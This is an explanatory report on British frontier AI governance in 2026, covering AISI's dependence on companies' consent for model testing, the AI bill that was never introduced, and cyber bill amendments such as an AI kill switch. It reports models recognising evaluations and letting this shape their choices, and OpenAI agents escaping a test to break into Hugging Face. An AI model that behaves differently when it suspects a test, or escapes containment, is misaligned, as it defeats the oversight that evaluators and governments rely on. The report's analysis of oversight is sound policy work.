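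Capability tests have a related weakness. Completing a simulated cyberattack shows that a model can do it, but if the model fails, the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools, and others may later get better results from it. A poor score is therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to a measurement of it.

The model may also recognise the test. Anthropic studies transcripts of its own behavioural tests with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. cheema complains that Anthropic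 gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results are too reassuring. More trials would not correct this, because they too would measure how the model behaves under test.

AISI's own directors have told the government much the same about the wider science. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November 2026, and Downing Street published it the next day. They said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that these will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also said that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a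 lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models.

Their main conclusion was that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They remained "highly uncertain" about this. A research institute has some reason to draw attention to its subject, but less reason to tell the prime minister that the available methods may not work. Burnham read the conclusion out to a parliamentary committee and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He wants the G20 countries to agree on principles during Britain's presidency in 2027, including independent verification of how companies develop AI. The government cannot offer such verification at home, because AISI can verify only what a company decides to show it.

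### Mythos 5.1 and the American queue

In June 2026 the US government placed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. The Department of Commerce was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions, but the episode showed that testing by consent had limits, because the US government could cut off British access to a model at short notice.

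Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access for pre-release testing, although American organisations did get access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

AISI had good reason to want to see Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report of test results that accompanied the release, described the model as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any the company had released. Anthropic also judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.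 The rating went from "very low" to "low". METR tested the model's ability to speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, but the public could use Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's brief public explanation was that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations", according to a company blog post quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic added that it was working with the American government to widen access, including to partners abroad, as quickly as possible. This suggests that the company was not entirely free to decide who could see the model, though it did not say that anyone had told it to exclude AISI. The Cabinet Office, answering for the institute, said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry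 partners, including Anthropic", without complaining or explaining why the test had not happened. AISI needs companies' permission for future tests, so it has little reason to criticise them in public.

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about the withheld model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the prime minister acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI.

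On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended the request to Politico, saying "they're American companies", and described it as the policy for "every new frontier model". Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared on 25 September.

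AISI did see some models that autumn. The evidence for each is of different quality:

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Probable: AISI tested it in the week of its release |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly withheld at the White House's request |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld at the White House's request |
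| Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Very likely: the system card has a section on AISI's tests |

The entry for Mythos 5.2 is based on a review of its system card by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on testing by AISI among the card's alignment assessments. Anthropic normally publishes a system card with the model, so AISI must have had its results ready by the release. Anthropic seems to have resumed cooperation within about ten weeks of leaving AISI out.

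AISI tested Astra in the week of its release, which is harder to fit with the American official's account. Either US agencies had already finished testing it, or the policy of giving them every frontier model first was less uniform than the official suggested. Letting American agencies go first need not do much harm if they finish quickly and the developer then waits for AISI. The harm is much greater if the developer releases the model as soon as the Americans have finished, because British testers then learn about a dangerous capability at the same time as the public.

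This is better evidence for dependence than for lack of capacity, because AISI had the staff and money to test Mythos 5.1. Some in Britain have proposed a legal right of access. It might bind a company that sells there, but the company's own government could still ask it not to comply.

### The unredacted METR report

Like AISI, METR has to ask companies for access. On 5 November 2026 it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data, then removed parts of the report before publication. According to METR, the removed parts contained most of the evidence it had found most informative.

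Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full text. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, confirmed METR's main finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of this acceleration came from using AI in the research, and White wrote that the company broadly agreed.

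White gave two reasons for withholding the rest: it was commercially very sensitive, and it could help other developers move faster. The second reason concerns safety as well as commerce, since a company that thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast should not want to help its rivals speed up. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. She also pointed to Anthropic's support for slowing down, including chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself.

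Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked the same day to be sent a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee of Parliament. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument. White's reasons are both good ones for not publishing, but neither explains why MPs could not read the report in confidence. Anthropic might reasonably fear a leak, but White did not make that argument. She mentioned the company's work with AISI but did not say whether the institute had seen the missing passages. If it had, somebody in the British government could at least check METR's reasoning. A Commons committee can formally order people in Britain to hand over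 documents, but it has no practical way of punishing a refusal, and Anthropic's headquarters are in San Francisco.

The committee has also struggled to arrange a meeting with AISI. In July 2026 it asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. A slow reply matters much less than a withheld report, but MPs rely on AISI to tell them what the companies will not.

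### Moving between government and the companies

AISI had to hire from the industry it examines to build its expertise. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI before joining and was also AI adviser to Keir Starmer when he was prime minister. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others came from government. Adam Beaumont, who was interim director earlier in 2026, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, now one of the directors, was Sunak's AI adviser in 2023.

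People also move from government to AI companies. Sunak, who founded the institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI a few months later to work on its dealings with governments. These moves are lawful, and former ministers have long taken jobs with companies they used to deal with. But the frontier AI industry is unusually small, so an official who hopes to work in it later has only a few possible employers, and they are the companies whose models AISI tests. There is no public evidence that this has softened a test result, though the secrecy around AISI's methods would make that hard to detect.

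Matt Clifford's case is more awkward because he did not leave government entirely. He helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the Labour government and served as the prime minister's AI adviser. He also chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. The science department plans to raise ARIA's budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. In 2026 Clifford accepted a senior role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as ARIA's chair.

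Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in a letter to Narayan on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She described the Anthropic post as a global lobbying role and the combination as "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before it agreed to the arrangement, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic through ARIA. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford step out of particular decisions.

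In the same letter, Onwurah asked about the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face in July. She wanted to know what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient. She gave Narayan until 18 September to reply and said she intended to publish his answer.

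## The British frontier AI bill that was never introduced

Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Over the next two years its ministers planned a short bill on testing, then a larger one that also covered copyright, but introduced neither. The reported reason changed with almost every delay. By the end of July 2026 the prime minister had left office and the department responsible for writing the law no longer existed.

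### The promise of July 2024

The new government set out its programme in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, twelve days after taking office. The wording on AI was more tentative than the manifesto's. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to put requirements on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) lists the Employment Rights Bill after the promise on workers' rights, but lists no bill after the next sentence, on AI.

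The press had expected Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, to announce an AI Bill. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond, found nothing in the speech's background notes about what the law would contain. It suggested that ministers, who had been in office for less than two weeks, might not have had time to work out the detail.

### What the short bill would have done

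Peter Kyle, the science secretary, had proposed a statutory code in February 2024, while still in opposition. It would have required AI companies to share their test data with the government. Deniston and colleagues write that companies would also have had to tell the government when they planned to develop a system above a certain level of capability, and to carry out safety tests with independent oversight.

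The bill ministers planned after the election was narrower. It would have required companies to provide their models to AISI for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Kyle told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that the bill would make the existing voluntary agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. He expected to legislate within a year. The leading American developers had just begun to voluntarily give AISI early access to their models, so the bill would mostly have required them to continue.

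A duty to submit models for testing needs only a few clauses, but they are hard to write. The bill would have had to define which models the duty covered. A developer cannot measure the capability of a model it has not yet trained, so Kyle's "level of capability" would probably have become a compute threshold, which ministers could change by secondary legislation. The bill would also have needed to say when a company must hand a model over, because testers who receive it the day before launch can do little. And unless the bill also gave AISI the power to block a release, a company could have submitted its model, read the institute's warning and released it anyway.

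Jurisdiction was another difficulty. A British law would most naturally apply to models available in Britain. Such a law could have covered Fable 5.1, which the public could use, but perhaps not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations.

These problems can explain a delay of some months, but not why there was no bill at all, because the European Union had already put a compute threshold in a law that came into force two weeks after the King's Speech.

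### Waiting for Washington

Ministers first expected to introduce the bill before Christmas 2024. Donald Trump won the American presidential election that November. By February 2025, three Labour sources were saying the bill would not appear until the summer at the earliest, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Ministers had become reluctant to risk discouraging investment in AI, particularly by American technology companies. The trade publication Computing attributes the repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration.

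At an AI summit in Paris that February, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned European governments against excessive regulation. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration, although the British government gave its own reasons, including that the text contained too little on national security.

The main obstacle had therefore become foreign policy. Most of the companies the bill would have covered were American, and Britain was hoping to avoid American tariffs at the time. This explanation relies largely on anonymous sources, but their accounts agree and the explanation fits the timing.

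*AI View* (2025), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reported in March that ministers were still publicly committed to legislation and would launch a public consultation "in due course". The summer date therefore looks doubtful even without Trump. British consultations often stay open for about twelve weeks, and officials then have to read the responses and settle the text. If this one had not opened by March, the bill was probably nowhere near ready, and the change in Washington gave ministers a reason not to hurry.

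Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, criticised the delay that month. She warned that ministers might be setting aside mandatory safety testing to align more closely with the Trump administration (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). Her criticism was awkward for the government because she belonged to the governing party and had no obvious interest in embarrassing it.

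There was a reasonable case for waiting, because AISI relied on the companies' goodwill for access. If Washington had told the companies to resist a legal duty, British testers could have ended up with less access than before. But delaying the bill did not secure that access either, if the White House did ask Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 to make British testers wait.

### A larger bill, tied to copyright

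In June 2025 Kyle delayed the bill again, by at least a year. Tech Monitor, citing the Guardian, reported that the plan had changed from a short bill on large language models to a more comprehensive one covering safety and copyright. The new bill would have to wait for the next session of Parliament, which sources thought might not begin until May 2026.

Copyright was by then the most heated argument in British technology policy. Developers train models on huge numbers of books, songs, pictures and articles, many of them copyrighted. In December 2024 the government had proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians and writers objected that they would have to police the use of their work, often without knowing who had copied it. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush supported campaigns against the plan.

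The dispute reached Parliament through a different bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about data protection and data sharing and did not contain the opt-out. Peers in the House of Lords used it to press for a duty on AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported in February that the bill had acquired provisions on AI. The government removed the disclosure duty in the Commons, the Lords voted for new versions of it, and the bill went back and forth between the two houses until June. It became law without the duty, but ministers had to promise reports on copyright and AI.

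Ministers hoped that a single AI bill could also settle the copyright dispute. Tech Monitor quotes a government source who saw it as a way "to find a solution on copyright". Kyle also promised MPs a cross-party parliamentary group on the subject. It made some sense to plan for copyright in the bill, because peers had just attached the issue to a bill about data and would surely have tried to do the same with an AI bill, however narrow its text.

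Bundling safety with copyright meant that safety rules had to wait for a settlement on copyright. The two subjects have little in common besides the companies involved. A testing duty would have affected a handful of developers, and the creative industries had no reason to oppose it. Copyright rules that protect the creative industries' income raise costs for every company that trains a model, including small British ones. A government can sometimes pass a difficult measure by bundling it with a popular one, but here it tied the less contested measure to one on which it was already losing votes in the Lords.

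No agreement on copyright followed. In March 2026 ministers accepted that neither the creative industry nor the technology industry had supported their earlier proposals. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of questions in the Lords that July, records a minister saying that the government would take the issue forward "over the summer and beyond". She did not commit to a statutory duty on developers to be open about their training data, which peers had been asking for since the data bill.

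This delay had less to do with the technology than any of the others. Ministers had chosen to link frontier AI regulation to copyright, although uncertainty about what frontier models could do had no bearing on how songwriters should be paid. Ministers could have separated the two issues again when the copyright talks stalled.

### The King's Speech of May 2026

Kyle moved to the business department in September 2025, and Liz Kendall replaced him. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill of either kind. Joe Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the omission conspicuous because the government had repeatedly committed to some form of AI legislation.

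Lack of parliamentary time, which governments often blame for a missing bill, is a weak explanation here. The session that opened in July 2024 lasted almost two years instead of the usual one, and Labour had won a Commons majority of more than 150 seats. The new programme also had room for the Regulating for Growth Bill and plenty of digital legislation. Jones lists bills touching cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition.

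*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) records Kendall's appearance before Onwurah's committee on 8 July, when she named the three things she was proudest of from her ten months in the job. The first was support for British AI companies, including a £500 million sovereign AI fund and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. The others were a ban on social media for under-16s and her work for women in science and technology. Her choices suggest where the department had spent its effort, though she could not have listed a law that did not exist.

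The social media ban is also some evidence against the idea that Britain dared not offend Washington, because the government pressed ahead with it even though most of the large platforms it affects are American. Ministers were prepared to quarrel with American companies over children's online safety, which had large and organised public support. The short AI bill had public sympathy but no comparable support, and people can firmly favour AI regulation without changing their vote because of it. Tech Monitor cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 88% of the British public wanted the government to be able to halt AI products that pose severe risks, and more than 75% preferred oversight by government or regulators to leaving safety to the companies.

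### Ministers' reasons and the critics' answers

Ministers gave their fullest public explanation in a short Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Harper, a Conservative, said that the government had dropped its original commitment and that he had not heard it explain why. Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the business and science departments, replied that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the government would regulate it at the point of use. She said that existing regulators understood their sectors and that laws such as the Online Safety Act already applied to some uses of AI. In January, ministers had asked 19 regulators for plans to enable safe innovation with AI.

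All of this was already true in July 2024, when the same government promised a law, so it cannot explain the change of plan. It also concerns the businesses and public bodies that use AI, whereas the promised law was meant for the companies that develop the most powerful models. The previous government had already acknowledged that sector regulators could struggle to enforce rules against those companies. Lloyd told peers that "most AI systems" should be regulated at the point of use. That left room for a separate law on the rest, but she did not suggest that one was coming.

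Harper had partly invited this answer. He described the abandoned promise as a commitment to legislate for a "cross-sector approach", which is closer to what the Conservatives had considered in 2023 than to Labour's plan to regulate a handful of developers. He wanted a short act that would give existing regulators a duty to adopt common principles, and he opposed a single AI regulator. He also urged the government to move quickly, because he feared it could repeat the experience of the Online Safety Act and still be talking about legislation in seven years' time.

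Lord Holmes of Richmond, another Conservative, led the debate and had been trying to pass an AI law since 2023. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill was a private member's bill, which is one introduced by a member of Parliament who is not a minister. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate the regulators and look for gaps between them. It would also have put principles similar to the white paper's into law, and required businesses that use AI to appoint a responsible officer and to let accredited auditors examine their systems. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when the general election was called for July.

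Mondaq's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* describes how Holmes reintroduced his bill in March 2025, after the government's own was delayed. Private members' bills rarely become law unless ministers give them parliamentary time. Starmer's government did not adopt this one, and it lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026. Holmes's bill would only partly have replaced the government's short bill. Under it, an auditor might have examined a frontier developer's systems, but it did not specifically require developers to give AISI a model before release.

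Peers returned to the subject on 16 July. The first questioner pointed out that AISI cannot compel companies to engage with it, and accused the government of a "wait and see" attitude. The minister answered that "we will legislate where we need to". The last questioner, almost certainly Holmes judging by the interests he declared, argued that regulating sector by sector left gaps in accountability and denied investors and citizens clear and consistent rules. He asked whether an AI bill would solve this. The minister said that the government would act if it found gaps in the law, and that it was fortunate to have AISI's advice.

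That answer was circular. Ministers wanted evidence of need before they would legislate, and they relied on AISI to supply much of it, but AISI could examine unreleased models only when their developers agreed. By delaying legislation, ministers were also delaying the power most likely to produce that evidence. Holmes's case for clarity would apply to almost any law about AI, so it was a weaker challenge to ministers than the simpler complaint that AISI lacked powers.

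### The testing plan that lapsed with Starmer

The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Starmer's government had worked on compulsory pre-release testing late in his time as prime minister, but that the work was lost in the turmoil of his last months. If so, some people in government were reconsidering testing, the central idea of the 2024 bill, while ministers in the Lords publicly defended regulation at the point of use.

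A newspaper report of unfinished work is not good evidence that a law was close, but it does fit Starmer's situation. He was already facing what Jones called his "sternest political test yet" at the time of the King's Speech in May. Someone would have had to defend the plan in Washington and persuade colleagues to add it to a programme the government had only just announced, and a prime minister fighting for his job was badly placed to do either. The obstacle here was the collapse of Starmer's authority, and neither AISI's expertise nor a better draft would have removed it.

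### The abolition of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 20 July, as he appointed his first cabinet. Kendall left the government and Burnham sacked Kyle, according to headlines accompanying Paul Jones (2026), *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*. Kendall and Kyle were the two cabinet ministers who had been responsible for the promised bill.

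Burnham divided DSIT's work among several parts of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gives the official account, and Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) adds some detail on AI.

| Responsibility | Where it went |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AISI, use of AI in the public sector | Cabinet Office |
| New AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
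| Science, frontier and emerging technologies, AI adoption and preparedness | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Government Digital Service, its AI incubator, online safety | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

Ministers argued that technology had become part of everything government does and no longer belonged in a separate department. Baroness Anderson defended the change in the Lords, saying it would create "a more coherent, agile and effective government framework", according to City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'*. Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the right to attend cabinet.

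Heloise Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the abolition a mistake because DSIT had been able to consider AI alongside the rest of digital policy and had just recovered from the upheaval of its creation. Narayan now had responsibilities in two departments rather than the support of a single one. Dunlop estimated that reorganisations like this cost up to hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. Onwurah worried about the departments taking on DSIT's responsibilities, which she said "may lack capacity to give them the attention they need" (Trendall (2026), in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

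DSIT had its own weaknesses. Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, who listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress in important policy areas. The frontier AI bill was one example. DSIT was abolished more than two months after the King's Speech had left the bill out, so the abolition cannot explain why there was no bill. It did make a fresh start slower, because somebody has to write instructions for the lawyers who draft a bill, negotiate with other departments and take the bill through Parliament. After July 2026, either the Cabinet Office, which had AISI, or the business department, which had frontier technologies, could plausibly claim that job.

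Officials and outsiders expected months of disruption. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* (Howse and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that critics feared legislation could stall, while supporters thought the new structure might eventually join up technology policy across government. Seven weeks after the announcement, ministers admitted that they had still not settled where parts of the old department would go (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). But the change also brought AISI closer to the prime minister, which could help a bill if he decided he wanted one.

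Copyright came up again that autumn, this time as a reason not to legislate at all. Narayan said at Labour's party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks being sued by the copyright owners, but the state does not forbid the training. The picture agency Getty Images had sued the developer Stability AI in the English courts, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law therefore offers little protection against a dangerous model trained in California, which British users can reach as easily as one trained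 in Britain.

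## Britain's dispute in late 2026 over legislating alone

Pressure for a British law on frontier AI grew after AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September Chi Onwurah questioned whether voluntary commitments were still enough. OpenAI itself called for legislation, so ministers could not assume that the companies would oppose it.

The government had never introduced the AI bill it promised in 2024, so the quickest way to legislate was to amend a bill already going through Parliament. The nearest fit was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

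### Peers' amendments to the cyber bill

The bill sets security duties for organisations that provide essential services such as health, energy and water. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that cut corners would face larger fines. According to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026), the bill had been in development for more than five years by November 2026, so work on it began before ChatGPT existed.

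Peers tried to bring AI into the bill in two ways. One was Baroness Kidron's proposal, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), to add "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill covers, alongside search engines. It was a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain what a bill means. Kidron's was meant to establish whether the bill already covered chatbots and large language models. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later added his name, and a revised note from UK Parliament extended the question to AI agents.

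Digital services covered by the bill must manage risks to the security of their networks and IT systems. That would help a developer protect a model from theft, but it is much less clear that it would help if the model attacked somebody else, as OpenAI's agents did.

Clement-Jones also proposed what became known as an AI kill switch. His clause would have let the government create "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or a widely used AI system. Before using them, a minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important network. The compromise would also have needed a reasonable likelihood of causing catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister would then have had seven days to report to Parliament.

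Much of the clause was about making such an order work. Data centre operators and AI providers would have had to install whatever equipment they needed to shut down on command, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could not have resumed until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules would have been a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Companies could have challenged enforcement in the High Court, which could have ordered compensation.

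The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an earlier version in the Commons as an amendment titled *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, but did not get a decision on it.

The kill switch would have been useful only in a narrow set of emergencies. A minister could not have used it until an AI system had compromised a network, so it would have been no use against a model that helps somebody plan an attack with a pathogen. Most frontier models also run in data centres abroad, where a British minister cannot have the power turned off. The provider could cut off its British users, but an attacker in another country could keep using the model against British targets. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a related objection, that Britain would still rely on foreign technology even if it could switch some of it off.

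Ministers rejected the AI amendments in early September. By mid-October they had decided that the bill needed an AI clause after all.

### The government's own clause

The first public sign of the change was a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan wrote that the government could not leave it to AI developers alone to judge and control the dangers of their own systems. He said the government was considering how the cyber bill could better deal with AI-driven attacks and loss of control. His examples included reporting near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

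The bill was already close to covering near misses. Its definition of an incident included events "capable of having" a harmful effect, although Baroness Neville-Jones had tried to narrow this to "likely to have". But as she pointed out in her note on the amendment, the duty to notify used tests of likelihood. If an AI agent entered a hospital's network and left without doing damage, the intrusion might therefore count as an incident that nobody had to report.

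Three months after the Hugging Face incident, Narayan also announced that officials were developing plans for how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He described this work as "the first steps".

The government tabled its clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose as helping the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry.

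Critics thought the clause went much further. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models. Companies that did not comply could face sanctions. The two descriptions are compatible, because investigating an incident properly might well involve inspecting the developer and testing its model. How far ministers could go without an incident would depend heavily on the secondary legislation.

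Smith explains that the clause would apply to developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier, broadly a supplier whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. The same could happen if the company built its own system on an open-weight model.

Suppose a British electricity company uses an American model to write the software that balances its network. The developer might qualify as a critical supplier, and officials could ask how the model behaves when it has access to control systems. If the developer refused to answer, the government could penalise it, and the regulator could put pressure on the electricity company, which has offices and assets in Britain. Pressure on the company may matter more in practice. If the company had instead downloaded an open-weight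 model from a Chinese developer, that developer might not know it had a British user, and it would be very difficult to collect a fine from it.

The clause would be less useful for testing models that no essential service uses. For example, no British hospital or power station depended on Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it only to American organisations. Ministers would have had to argue that they could test it because Anthropic supplied other models. It is also unclear whether a cyber law would let them test whether a model could help with biological weapons. The clause is therefore a poor substitute for the general testing duty that Labour planned in 2024, though it could give the state its first legal means of examining a foreign developer's model for safety.

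As introduced in 2025, the bill allowed fines for the most serious breaches of up to £17 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A developer with revenue of £20 billion could be fined £800 million. A company that wanted to keep doing business in Britain would take such a penalty seriously.

Smith also objected to how ministers introduced the clause. They tabled it at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. She was right that peers had little time, but anything the Lords add to a bill has to go back to the Commons. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered the Lords amendments on 24 November. Such debates are usually short, and MPs do not examine the new text line by line in committee as they would a new bill.

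The haste is harder to justify because so much was left for later. Broad powers help when the technology changes quickly, since ministers can adjust the rules without a new act. But Parliament was asked to approve the powers before anyone had settled who would use them, or when. A broad clause also let ministers postpone deciding how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Breese described a government that wanted to lead the world on AI safety but was struggling to agree on either question.

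Regulators may also lack capacity. The bill relies on several sector regulators, and Clement-Jones responded by proposing to replace them with a single Office for Cyber Resilience. A week before the November debate, the Lords National Resilience Committee urged ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce the rules. Few of the regulators could test a frontier model without help from AISI.

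The bill had still not become law on 30 November, when Andy Burnham, the prime minister, promised to pass it. He also announced another amendment, a commitment to review whether the bill should cover government services. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had just drawn attention to their exclusion, and Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI.

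### The committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party. The committee found ten "critical gaps" in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

The lack of statutory access to models is one of the most important obstacles to regulating AI safety. It left AISI vulnerable to losing access, as happened in September with early access to several American models. The committee wanted to protect and strengthen AISI's voluntary work with the companies, but did not think this could guarantee that they would hand over a model or tell the government when something had gone wrong.

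The Hugging Face incident illustrates a different gap, the lack of controls on what companies do with models before release. A law that applies only when a product goes on sale would not have covered those agents, because OpenAI was still testing them internally. The committee listed training, internal use and containment under this gap. These are also the activities Britain would find hardest to supervise, because most of them take place in another country.

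The committee also found that developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before releasing a model. A drug company, by contrast, has to satisfy the regulator that its drug is acceptably safe, and the regulator does not have to wait until it can prove that patients are dying. For frontier models, it is hard to decide what evidence would be enough. Good test results alone would not be, for the same reasons that limit AISI's own tests. The first gap the committee identified, the lack of agreed definitions of harm and acceptable risk, would have to be closed before this one, because a regulator would otherwise have no standard for judging the evidence.

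Mandatory incident reporting would be much easier to introduce. Parliament would need to define an incident and set a deadline, as the cyber bill already does for attacks on essential services. Companies would not have to delay a product, and officials would learn about failures that developers can currently choose not to disclose. The duty would work badly if companies interpreted the definition narrowly or sent officials too many trivial reports, but an agency could correct either problem by revising its guidance.

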